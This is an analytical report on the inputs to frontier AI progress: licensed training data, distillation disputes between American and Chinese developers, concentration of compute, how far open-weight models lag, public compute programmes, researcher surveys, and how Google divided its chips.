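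A smaller experiment gives a better estimate of how much the licence restriction lowers performance. Kandpal and colleagues trained several models with 1.7 billion parameters in the same way, each on 28 billion tokens from a different collection. The Common Pile model averaged 40.8 on seven tests, ahead of the models trained on earlier openly licensed collections. The model trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of web pages, averaged 43.7. The licence restriction therefore lowered the average by about three points compared with good web text. The comparison with LLaMA 7B does not show this gap because developers have become better at selecting web text since 2023.

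Quantity is a bigger problem for the frontier. After filtering, the Common Pile came to 1.8 terabytes, or about 460 billion tokens, so many sources had to be repeated six times to train Comma-1T. If a developer could repeat the whole collection four times with no loss of quality, it would have enough text, at 20 tokens per parameter, for a model with 92 billion parameters. Training that model would take about 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 400 times less than Grok 3. About half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later, so the stock took about five years to double, while the text a frontier developer needs doubles in less than a year at the rate assumed above.

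Respecting websites' refusals leaves far more training text than requiring an open licence. A team led by two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre took the first approach with Apertus, a pair of models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report training both on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the text in languages other than English. They collected the refusals in force in January 2025 and also applied them to older copies of the same sites.

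Apertus was trained on more than 30 times as many tokens as the filtered Common Pile contains. Training the larger model took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP on up to 4,096 chips. That is 13 times the compute used for Covenant-72B and about a sixtieth of that used for Grok 3. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that Apertus is the strongest model of its size on multilingual tests among those whose developers also publish the training data and code. They say it also beats some open-weight models whose developers keep the data secret. Apertus shows that a public institution can get enough permitted text for a large model. However, Hernández-Cano and colleagues didn't train a second 70-billion-parameter model on unrestricted text, so their results don't show how the refusals affected performance at that size.

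A law that let owners keep their text out of training data might delay frontier models by weeks, whereas one that required an open licence for every document could stop pretraining from growing until developers bought permission or found a substitute. Either law would probably slow newcomers more than the leading developers if the leaders could keep using text they had already collected.

### Government data and Chinese software firms

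Governments hold data that nobody can copy from the web. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) examines what happened when Chinese police agencies gave some of their data to private firms that made facial recognition software. This software needs many pictures of the same faces from different angles. In one contract, a city's police asked for a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

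Beraja and colleagues compared only firms that had police contracts. Comparing them with firms that had none would be misleading, because a police contract brings money, reputation and political connections as well as data. They called a contract data-rich if the local authorities had bought more surveillance cameras per person than the median, and data-scarce otherwise. They then compared how many new products firms in each group registered before and after their first contract.

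Over three years, firms with data-rich contracts released about 1.9 more commercial products than firms with data-scarce ones (95% interval about 0.8 to 2.9), an increase of 20.2% over the level before the contract. They also released 2.9 more government products, an increase of 51.9%. The gain in commercial products from the data seems to have outweighed any loss from engineers moving to police work.

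The two groups' output followed similar paths before the contracts, and the result held when Beraja and colleagues controlled for age, capital and past output. Those controls matter because firms with data-rich contracts were older and had more capital, so they might have grown faster anyway. The researchers found little sign that the size or location of the contract explained the gain. The causal claim is fairly convincing for these firms but weaker for the whole industry, because some of the extra products may have taken sales from firms with less data.

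A firm can use data from one job to build products for other customers, and this part of the result probably carries over to language models. A developer that processed hospital or tax records for a government could gain in the same way if the contract and privacy law allowed it. Fan and colleagues' medical results also suggest that specialised records are worth more than another batch of ordinary web pages.

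The effect is probably not the same size for language models. Police video had few private substitutes, while language model developers start with trillions of tokens of public text. The study also counts products, and a firm can release many products without advancing the best technology, so it is better evidence that data helps firms compete than that data speeds up progress at the frontier. Because the agencies gave data only to their contractors, the study doesn't show what would have happened if every firm had received it.

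### Learning from a stronger model's answers

In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers to many questions, along with its written reasoning when that is visible. The developer can discard answers it finds to be wrong. Without the stronger model, the developer would have to pay experts to write these worked examples or find them by trial and error.

Laboratories routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about training on a competitor's model, which most leading companies' terms forbid. It began in 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that was close to the best American ones but had needed less compute. OpenAI said it was reviewing evidence of improper distillation. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI told a committee of the US Congress in February 2026 that DeepSeek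 was trying to "free-ride" on American research. DeepSeek had not publicly answered the allegations by then.

Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about four-fifths of the exchanges to MiniMax, which leaves at most about a fifth for DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

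In September, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the stronger claim that distillation was the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy and significantly shortened their timelines (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). China rejected the accusations and threatened countermeasures, Tom's Hardware reports.

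Nobody in this dispute has published a measurement of how much time distillation saves. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the disclosures don't show how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector. The accusers also have interests at stake. Anthropic competes with these companies and has long supported export controls on chips. It argues that distillation on this scale needs advanced chips, so the controls still work. That may be true, but training on 16 million exchanges takes far less compute than pretraining a large model.

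If an average exchange contained 1,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would come to 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of what Apertus trained on. That is too little to replace pretraining, but it can matter a lot in the later stages of training, where a limited number of good examples can teach a model to reason, write programs or use tools. A follower that had done its own pretraining could save months in those later stages, though we can only guess how many.

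Distillation mainly affects how quickly followers catch up. A follower can't collect answers from a model it can't use, so even a perfect copying method would leave it some time behind. To pass the leader, it needs new methods or more training of its own. A leader can lengthen the lag by keeping its best model private, as OpenAI has done with some of its models. If the four-month lag of open-weight models grows after companies get better at blocking distillation, that would be better evidence of distillation's importance than the number of fraudulent accounts.

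American developers also use Chinese models to train their own. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Moonshot had published Kimi's parameters, so nobody needed a false account to use them. Supporters of wider access hope for this kind of result, where one company's release saves another some work.

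### Could sharing reduce the reward for collecting data?

A company that pays for good data expects to profit from a better model before others catch up. Suppose a dataset brings in $100 million a month while no rival has an equivalent. If rivals need 12 months to catch up, the company can spend up to $1.2 billion on the data and still break even. If distillation cuts that to four months, the limit falls to $400 million. A dataset that costs between these two amounts is then no longer worth collecting, and frontier models don't get the improvement it would have brought.

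Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes an OpenAI memo that makes this kind of complaint about free-riding. But a complaint about lost profits is weak evidence of lost research. The security agencies say the copying campaigns go back to at least late 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept rapidly increasing their compute spending since then, so copying has not stopped them from investing, although they might have invested more without it.

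Copying can also push a leading company to develop new models more often, because it needs them to stay ahead if its advantage lasts four months instead of twelve. This is like the escape effect that Aghion and colleagues described. Copying could therefore affect data collection differently from the frontier as a whole. A company might spend less on exclusive datasets and more on reinforcement learning, which depends less on collected text.

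Computer Weekly notes that American developers who complain about distillation are themselves accused of training on other people's work without permission. The wave of websites restricting access after mid-2023 suggests that many site owners won't keep sharing on those terms. The restrictions don't show that site owners are writing less. If they started to, the loss would grow each year and affect both leading developers and those behind them.

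This risk is much smaller for data that a government collects for its own purposes. The Chinese police would have installed cameras whether or not software firms benefited, so giving the firms access didn't weaken the reason to collect the video. Research papers that public grants have already paid for are similar. Opening such data could speed up many developers without discouraging the people who produce it.

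### Who can afford licences and settlements

Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying the people who wrote pretraining text, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars. They add that damages in the lawsuits against AI developers could also reach billions. The New York Times, for example, has sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles.

A licence or settlement that cost every developer $1 billion would equal 2% of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. If OpenAI cut its compute by 2% to pay for it, its largest training run would be delayed by less than five days, given that training runs grow fivefold a year. For MiniMax, the licence would cost seven times the $141 million it spent on all its R&D compute in the period that Denain and Wu studied. A fixed price would therefore hardly affect the frontier, but it could shut out smaller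 developers.

The form of the payment could change this. A fee set as a share of revenue would take the same proportion from both companies and almost nothing from a university. A settlement for past copying falls on developers that have already trained on the disputed text, so it can cost the leaders more than newcomers. But a leader can pay and keep selling its models, while a much smaller claim might bankrupt a start-up. If a publisher sold an exclusive licence to its archive, only the highest bidder could train on it.

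Publishing training data also carries a legal risk, because copyright owners can see what it contains. The Pile, an earlier public dataset, has already faced takedown demands. A company that keeps its data secret is harder to challenge, so strict enforcement could discourage the sharing that helps small developers most, unless developers use only permitted text, as the Comma and Apertus teams did.

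A government could instead buy one licence that covered every developer in the country. The archive could serve a hundred developers as easily as one, though publishers would probably ask for a higher price. Small developers would gain the most, since the leaders could have bought the archive anyway. The leaders would also save money, which they could spend on chips.

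## Statistics and surveys of the AI field

Since 2024, ownership of AI chips has become more concentrated, and the best AI models have improved faster than before. Together, these trends look like evidence that concentration speeds up AI development.

### Two trends that rise together

| | Early 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI compute that five hyperscalers own | 63% | 71% |
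| Best score on the *Epoch Capabilities Index* | 126.5 (Claude 3 Opus) | 155.1 (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
| Compute that OpenAI uses, in H100-equivalents | 103,000 | 1.74 million |

All of these figures come from Epoch AI, and the last row starts at the end of 2023. They can't show that one trend caused another. Any two quantities that rise steadily have a correlation close to 1, and the world's total number of AI chips would correlate with the capability scores as closely as the hyperscalers' share of them does. Eight quarters of data are probably too few to check whether models improved more when concentration rose more. The shares are also uncertain. Nvidia has disclosed that four or five customers provided about half of its data-centre revenue, but Epoch AI had to use analysts' estimates to divide those sales among them.

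By a rough calculation, concentration could have contributed about one of the 29 points that the best score gained. The hyperscalers' share rose by a factor of 1.13. If the world's stock of AI compute grew 2.5- to 3-fold a year, it rose five- to sevenfold over the same seven quarters, so almost all of the hyperscalers' extra compute came from growth in the total. With the compute used in training runs growing fivefold a year, 13% more compute is equivalent to about four weeks of progress, or roughly one point.

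The effect is larger when measured by who uses the chips. OpenAI's compute grew 17-fold in two years, so at the same assumed rates its share of the world's total grew between 1.9- and 2.7-fold. If its share had stayed the same, OpenAI would have ended 2025 with the compute it actually had five to eight months earlier. That delay would account for six to ten of the 29 points if capability depended only on OpenAI's compute, but it also depends on other factors.

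The timing of the speed-up in AI progress fits new training methods better than it fits concentration. Concentration rose gradually, but progress sped up suddenly when the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The pace has hardly changed since then. By Epoch AI's scores, the frontier rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 (August 2025) and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). If concentration had set the pace, we would expect the pace to have kept rising with it.

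Epoch AI also looked for the acceleration in WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, but found none. A model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Concentrating chips in fewer organizations should have improved results on this test too, whereas reinforcement learning on other kinds of problems might not have helped. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a modest acceleration could have gone unnoticed.

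Total spending is another confounder. According to Epoch AI, the hyperscalers' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, reaching $156 billion in the first quarter of 2026. AI has also started to help with AI research. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling about every month.

AI progress may also cause concentration. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, by Epoch AI's estimate. Customers and investors would hardly have paid for that if its models had stopped improving. Good models attract money, which buys a larger share of the chips, so this could happen even if concentration did nothing to speed up progress.

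### Who builds the leading models

Universities fell behind in large training runs years ago. *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West, 2023) cites a finding that the largest academic model of recent years used 1% of the compute of the largest industry model. Because the compute used in training runs grows fivefold a year, this hundredfold gap amounts to almost three years of growth.

No university has set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index since GPT-4. Between March 2023 and June 2026, 18 models, including GPT-4, raised the overall record in Epoch AI's data. OpenAI built 13 of them, Anthropic three and Google DeepMind two. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, which was trained over the internet, scored 100 in November 2024, 36 points below the best model at the time.

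More developers are now close behind the record holders. In the year after GPT-4's release, only one other developer in the data, Anthropic, matched its score. In the year after GPT-5's release, at least nine did: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, SpaceXAI, Z.ai, Meta, Moonshot, Alibaba, Thinking Machines and DeepSeek. Some of those matches are within the margin of error, but the difference between one and nine is too large for that to matter much. So capability spread to more developers while ownership of chips became more concentrated.

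Some of the followers used far less compute than the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, an eleventh of the compute used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only 1.8 points lower. It scored slightly higher than Grok 4, which took about 86 times as much compute. If better methods triple the effect of each FLOP every year, six months of progress explains less than a twofold saving. The rest may come from distillation, or from training methods that matter more than the size of the run. Errors in the estimates may also explain part of it, because Epoch AI labels its compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative.

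Money invested in new AI companies tends to go to the same few owners of chips. Vipra and Myers West quote the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz as saying that companies had spent more than 80% of their capital on compute. At that rate, a start-up that raises $100 million spends over $80 million of it with its chip supplier, usually a cloud company. Google claimed that 70% of generative AI start-ups used its cloud, though Vipra and Myers West advise caution about that number. These figures are from 2023, but start-ups that rent compute still pass money to the owners of the chips. Spreading venture funding over many such start-ups therefore adds users of compute but few new owners.

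### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap in score was 8 points. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points.

For each leading open-weight model, the table below uses published scores to show how much earlier a closed model first reached the same score, and the gap in score between the open model and the best closed model on the day the open model came out.

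| Open-weight model | Release | Score | First closed model at that level | Lag | Points behind the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1 | 1.1 months | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | o3 | 3.3 months | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | o3 | 7.5 months | 6.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 5.7 months | 6.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 months | 7.6 |
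| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 6.9 months | 10.5 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 months | 5.2 |

(Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's parameters about two weeks after the model's release, which would lengthen its lag slightly.)

By this rule, the four models from 2026 lag by an average of 5.5 months, somewhat longer than Epoch AI's estimate of four months. Most scores are uncertain by two or three points, about as much as the frontier gains in two months, so the lag depends a good deal on what counts as a match. Epoch AI also revises its scores as new results come in. For example, Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1 in one edition and 152.6 in a later one.

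The table also shows how fast open-weight models advanced relative to closed ones. In the ten months from DeepSeek-R1 to DeepSeek-V3.2, open-weight models made as much progress as closed models had made in only four months. In the next seven and a half months, up to Kimi K3, they made as much progress as closed models had made in more than ten. Over the whole period, they advanced at about 80% of the speed of closed models. A single strong or weak release changes these numbers a lot, but open-weight developers have clearly not fallen years behind, even though the largest developers were adding chips very fast.

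In cybersecurity, the measured gap between open-weight and closed models varies by test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, ran two kinds of test for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* In one, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In the other, models had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released almost seven months before it.

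AISI puts the overall lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It considers the results from simulated network attacks weaker evidence because it had few networks to test on. A model can also get stuck in a long attack because it loses track of its plan rather than because it lacks cyber skills. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 on its own cyber index.

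These measurements compare today's open-weight models with older closed ones, so they don't show when anyone will match today's closed models. AISI saw unusually large jumps in cyber capability from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models of April 2026, and warns that its results can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps. Epoch AI's later estimate may mean that open-weight models have been slow to do so, or the two cyber tests may measure different skills.

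Estimates for other skills also differ. On a test of following furniture assembly from photographs, open-weight models trail by about seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier on a general index from the company Artificial Analysis. A single figure for the lag hides this variation. Someone worried about cyberattacks has more time than the four-month average suggests, but still only about half a year.

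### Whether open release also hurries the leaders

Open-weight models put pressure on the leaders' prices. On tasks that both models always solved in AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Customers who don't need to do harder tasks have a strong reason to switch, so the leaders can charge high prices only for work that open-weight models can't yet do. As with distillation, the leaders then have more reason to release better models soon but less revenue to pay for developing them.

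DeepSeek-R1 offers a rough test of which effect is stronger. It came out in January 2025, about a month after the closed model it matched, which was the shortest lag of any open-weight model in the table. If R1 had sped up the leading developers much, the frontier should have risen faster during 2025, but Epoch AI describes a straight line since September 2024, with no bend after R1. This is only weak evidence against a large effect, because noise could hide a small effect and the leaders might have slowed down without R1.

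Leading developers can also publish models without giving up their lead. Two days before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that scored 9 points lower. Other developers got a useful model to study and build on, but it gave them little help in catching up with GPT-5.

### Public computing programmes

The United States' National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), the European Union's AI factories and gigafactories, India's AI Mission and the UK's AI Research Resource aim to give researchers or smaller companies access to chips. How much they can do depends on their size, so the next table shows what clusters of different sizes could achieve if every chip worked on one training run. The figures are calculated from Epoch AI's compute estimates, assuming that chips run at 40% of the H100's peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision.

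| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Share of OpenAI's compute, end of 2025 | Time to train Kimi K2.5 | Time to train GPT-5 | Time to train Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 5.5 months | 5 years | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | 17 days | 6 months | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 6% | 2 days | 19 days | 5 months |

A public cluster with less than a hundredth of OpenAI's chips could train a model like Kimi K2.5 in under three weeks, but only if other users waited and the organisers already knew what to train. It would be almost no use for training at the scale of Grok 4. Public computing programmes are much more likely to affect how fast developers catch up and the search for methods than to produce the most capable model. Apertus, the Swiss model trained on up to 4,096 chips, is a good example of what a public centre can build with a cluster of this size.

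National AI programmes also have much smaller budgets than the largest companies. Vipra and Myers West report that in 2023, national programmes were worth hundreds of millions of dollars, while Amazon announced $35 billion for data centres in Virginia alone. The UK planned to spend £100 million on compute, which would cover roughly one day of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 (about $137 million a day).

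Vipra and Myers West also object to how such programmes get their chips. The original NAIRR proposal would have amounted to one or a few contracts with large cloud companies, giving researchers more compute but sending the government's money to companies that already owned the chips. When chips are scarce, as they were in 2026, renting them for researchers also leaves fewer for other customers. In June of that year, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to generate tokens was growing three- to fourfold a year and demand about tenfold.

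The number of papers from grant winners would be a poor measure of success, because committees choose strong applicants who might have published anyway. Comparing applicants who barely won with those who barely lost would be more informative. Even then, extra papers could reflect a shift from projects that need few chips to projects that need many, without any increase in useful discoveries.

### What researchers say about the causes of progress

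The statistics can't separate the effects of different inputs, but researchers can estimate them in surveys. In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI venues (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). It asked some of them to estimate how much slower AI progress would have been if only half as much of one input had been available over the past decade. The inputs were researchers' effort, the fall in the cost of computation, work on training datasets, funding, and progress in algorithms.

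Respondents thought progress would have slowed most if computing costs had fallen half as much, and least if researchers' effort or algorithmic progress had been halved. But the differences were fairly small and opinions varied widely. Grace and colleagues conclude that the answers don't support the common view that cheap computing is the dominant cause of progress.

That conclusion depends on respondents having understood "half" in the same way. Suppose chips gave 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, so that a computation costing $100 at the start of the decade cost about $3.50 at the end. Half the fall could mean a final price of $52, which is 15 times the real one. It could also mean that the price halved half as many times, which gives about $19, or five times the real price. Half the funding simply means half the money. If funding had been half as large throughout but had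 grown at the same rate, the scaling calculation would predict a one-off delay of about five months. So respondents may have ranked computing costs first partly because halving the fall in costs was a bigger change than halving funding.

Grace and colleagues suspected misunderstandings too, because unusually many people answered 0% or 100%. A 100% answer means that half the input would have produced no progress, which is hard to believe for any of the five inputs. People gave these answers even though the researchers test their questions by having people talk through their answers aloud, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

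Wording strongly affected answers in other parts of the survey. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked about every occupation, the date was 2116. Even on the question about tasks, people who were given a probability and asked for a year expected this in 17 years, while those given a year and asked for a probability expected it in 34. Answers about how a past decade might have gone differently are probably no more stable.

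Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed more than 400 AI researchers about what limited their work. More of them named talent than compute as an important reason for a project's success, as a priority if they had more money, and as a limit on which projects they could take on. They also rejected projects for lack of data more often than for lack of compute.

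This result is compatible with the AI Impacts survey, where researchers' effort ranked near the bottom, because the two surveys had different questions. A researcher can believe that cheap chips drove the past decade of progress and still find that the next project mainly needs another good engineer.

CSET found little difference between universities and companies. Academics spent less money on compute but reported similar hardware use and similar worries about being unable to contribute in future. They were more likely to say that their needs were growing faster than their access, but most didn't regard compute as a major reason to leave for industry. These results are compatible with the hundredfold gap that Vipra and Myers West cite, because that gap concerns the largest models, and most researchers in companies never work on a model of that size.

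The heaviest compute users' answers matter most for the pace of frontier AI development. CSET found that these users worried more about compute than other respondents did and more often wanted to spend extra money on it. CSET warns that large public clusters could widen existing inequalities in compute use, since the people best able to use them already use the most compute. More respondents wanted grant funding than any other kind of government help, though many also wanted compute. Grants let researchers decide whether chips, data or hiring a colleague would help more.

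Self-reports are reasonably good evidence of what researchers want and how they would spend more money, but weaker evidence of what holds a field back. People choose projects that fit the chips they have, so someone who gave up on large models years ago may honestly report no shortage. Researchers who left the field because they couldn't get chips don't appear in the sample.

Both surveys also asked about the amount of resources, not how they were distributed. A respondent could expect AI development to slow down if the world's funding were halved, but to speed up if the existing funding were divided among twice as many laboratories.

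## Case reports: Google's divided compute and China's restricted supply

OpenAI moved ahead of Google with the release of GPT-3 in 2020, although Google had invented the Transformer three years earlier and had plenty of computing power. One explanation is that Google divided its chips among too many people. In China, by contrast, US rules have kept the best chips from developers since 2022, and many of the chips the country does have are spread across local data centres.

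### Google Brain's market for chips

Until 2023, Google had two large AI laboratories. Jeff Dean, one of Google's earliest employees, co-founded Google Brain in 2011, and Google bought DeepMind, a London company, in 2014. David Luan led engineering at OpenAI while it was scaling up GPT-3, then spent about a year leading Google's work on language models. In Latent Space's podcast interview *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, he blames the failure on a system called the Brain Credit Marketplace.

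Researchers at Brain received credits to buy chips at prices that depended on supply and demand. According to Luan, anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues not to do any work. Suppose 100 researchers share 1,000 chips equally. Each has ten, enough for small experiments, but a 200-chip job needs 20 people's credits. Nineteen of them have to put their own projects aside for a paper that will mostly help the twentieth person's career.

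Luan thinks a research leader should move chips to the few ideas that are working and shut down some of the others, and he says nobody at Google did this. Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, already wanted to build a trillion-parameter model. Luan says Google "would have destroyed us" if it had given Shazeer half its AI chips.

Google owned all the chips, but the credits divided control of them. This affected the size of the largest possible job just as divided ownership would have.

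The case is also evidence that the successors of a broken-up company would struggle to pool their chips. By the earlier estimate, ten owners training one model together would cut the delay from about 17 months to a little over three. Brain's researchers had one employer, fast links between their machines and no competition law to worry about. If they still couldn't agree on a giant job, ten rival companies would find it harder, so the three-month estimate is probably too optimistic.

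Luan's account has weaknesses. He was still at OpenAI when it scaled up GPT-3, so he saw Google's credit system from the inside only afterwards. He had also helped build GPT-3, and people on a winning team tend to attribute their success to their own way of working. And before Google merged its laboratories, it trained PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters that was published in April 2022 and took about eight times as much training compute as GPT-3. Either the credit system had changed by then or researchers could get around it when managers cared enough.

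Luan's evidence about Google makes it plausible that an organisation with enough chips for a large training run may fail to do one because no one controls enough of them. But we can't estimate the average size of this effect from one company's history, because we have no comparable company with the same researchers and a central chip budget.

### The merger of Brain and DeepMind

The same problem existed one level up, between Brain and DeepMind. Both were building general-purpose models, and The Next Web described them as rival internal camps. In The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, Dean recalls writing a half-page memo arguing that this was silly because Google was splitting both its compute and its best ideas between teams that weren't really collaborating.

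PaLM gives some idea of how much the second problem, the separation of ideas, may have set Google back. Brain trained it on 780 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per parameter. DeepMind's Chinchilla results, published at about the same time, implied that 20 tokens per parameter was much better. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, a smaller model trained on more text would have reached PaLM's predicted loss with roughly 40% less compute. This figure is rough because the formula was not fitted to PaLM's training text. Even with closer contact between the laboratories, the results might have come too late to change the run. But by this estimate, the separation of ideas could have set Google back almost as much as the separation of chips.

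Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, gave a simpler reason for merging. He said that even Google "didn't have enough compute" for two frontier projects (interview with Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*).

Google announced the merger on 20 April 2023. Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, said that combining the teams would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" (Fortune, 2023). Hassabis became head of the new Google DeepMind, while Dean gave up his management role and became chief scientist. The merged laboratory focused on one family of models, Gemini. Dean told Goldman (2024), in *Google chief scientist Jeff Dean*, that Google could now "pool the compute" for one large-scale effort instead of several fragmented ones. In 2024 Google also brought its machine-learning infrastructure teams together, and Pichai gave "smarter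 compute allocation" as one purpose of the change in Google's *Building for our AI future*.

The scaling calculation predicts a modest gain from pooling compute. If Brain and DeepMind had equal amounts, pooling doubled what the largest run could use, a gain of three to five months. Google would also have avoided some duplicated work, though that benefit is harder to measure.

Gemini's record has varied by much more than five months. Google merged Brain and DeepMind only a month after GPT-4's release, but on the *Epoch Capabilities Index* it didn't match GPT-4 within a year of that release. In November 2025, Gemini 3 was arguably the best model in the world, and OpenAI declared an internal emergency, which it called a "code red". By August 2026, Google's best released model ranked eighth or ninth by one count. These changes all came after the merger, so the earlier division can't explain them.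 The merger may have helped Google recover, but something else had at least as much influence on its position.

### Caution, focus and talent

A rival explanation for Google's slow start is caution about releasing products. The research firm SemiAnalysis says DeepMind had a chatbot a year before ChatGPT but could not release it because Google feared disrupting its core business. Such caution explains why Google's chatbot was late better than it explains why OpenAI was first to train a model like GPT-3, two years before ChatGPT came out. But holding back a product can also slow research. Dean says developers learn invaluable lessons about what works when many people use their model, and a company that keeps its chatbot private learns fewer of them.

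Luan himself gives focus as a reason for OpenAI's win. OpenAI chose a few big bets, while Google's researchers mostly wrote papers in small groups. The effect of focus is hard to separate from that of the credit system, because a laboratory acts on its priorities by giving them chips. Google would also have lost if it had controlled its compute centrally but had no interest in giant language models.

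Google's later record suggests that a unified laboratory can also focus on the wrong thing. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three DeepMind engineers said Google's delays in 2026 happened because it had failed to prioritize coding. One traced the mistake to summer 2025, when Google was busy protecting its search traffic and trying to beat OpenAI at chat, and said that it takes a company months to notice such an error. Pooling compute removes a protection against these mistakes. Two independent laboratories might have made different choices, and the one that chose coding could have made up for the other's mistake.

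M.G. Siegler, a former partner at Google's venture fund, describes nearly the opposite problem in *Google’s Mind Is Now Less Deep*. He complains of in-fighting, bureaucracy and "a dozen AI coding projects", although he says he has no inside information. Both accounts could be right if Google started its coding work late and then let too many teams do it. In that case, the merger unified the main model but not everything built around it.

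The third possible explanation is the loss of talent. In one week of June 2026, Google lost Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, to Anthropic. Employees told Nolan that rivals were poaching aggressively and that some colleagues wanted shares in companies about to go public. They also mentioned frustration at being behind. Cause and effect are therefore hard to separate, because a laboratory that falls behind for any reason may lose people and then fall further behind.

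### August 2026 and the dispute over compute

On 5 August 2026, Google announced that Hassabis was giving up day-to-day control of DeepMind and that Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, was taking over. The same day, Dean left with three other senior researchers, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, to found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research. Google had promised its next leading model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, for June, but missed that date and a later one in July.

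Two days later, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) declared in the SemiAnalysis article *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* that DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory. They blamed departures, a slow and timid culture, and poor allocation of compute. They wrote that Google's cloud business had won a fight with the Gemini team over chips. They estimated that more than 20% of the TPUs (Google's own AI chips) shipped between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027 would go directly to Anthropic. Google also rented hundreds of thousands more to Anthropic.

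Google disputes much of this account. It did not attribute the leadership change to delayed models, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), and Pichai cited "world-class compute" in his memo to staff. SemiAnalysis reported that Google had silently cancelled Gemini 3.5 Pro, but a Google spokesperson told Nolan that the model was in testing. SemiAnalysis also sells research to investors, and its chip and revenue figures are its own estimates.

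The timing doesn't fit the charge very well either. Most of the direct sales to Anthropic fall after Google missed its June deadline, so they can't have caused that delay. Rented chips might have contributed, but by Epoch AI's median estimates, Google DeepMind had about a third more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025. Although the estimates are uncertain and the chips may have moved in 2026, the figures don't support the claim that Google fell behind Anthropic for lack of compute.

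The sales could set Google back more in the future. Suppose Google keeps 80% of its new chips and DeepMind gets a third of those, or about 27% of the total. If DeepMind also got the 20% that Google sells to Anthropic, its supply of new chips would be about 75% larger. If the compute used in training runs grows fivefold a year, that difference equals about four months of growth. A four-month delay would matter in a close race, but it is far too short to keep Google from the frontier permanently.

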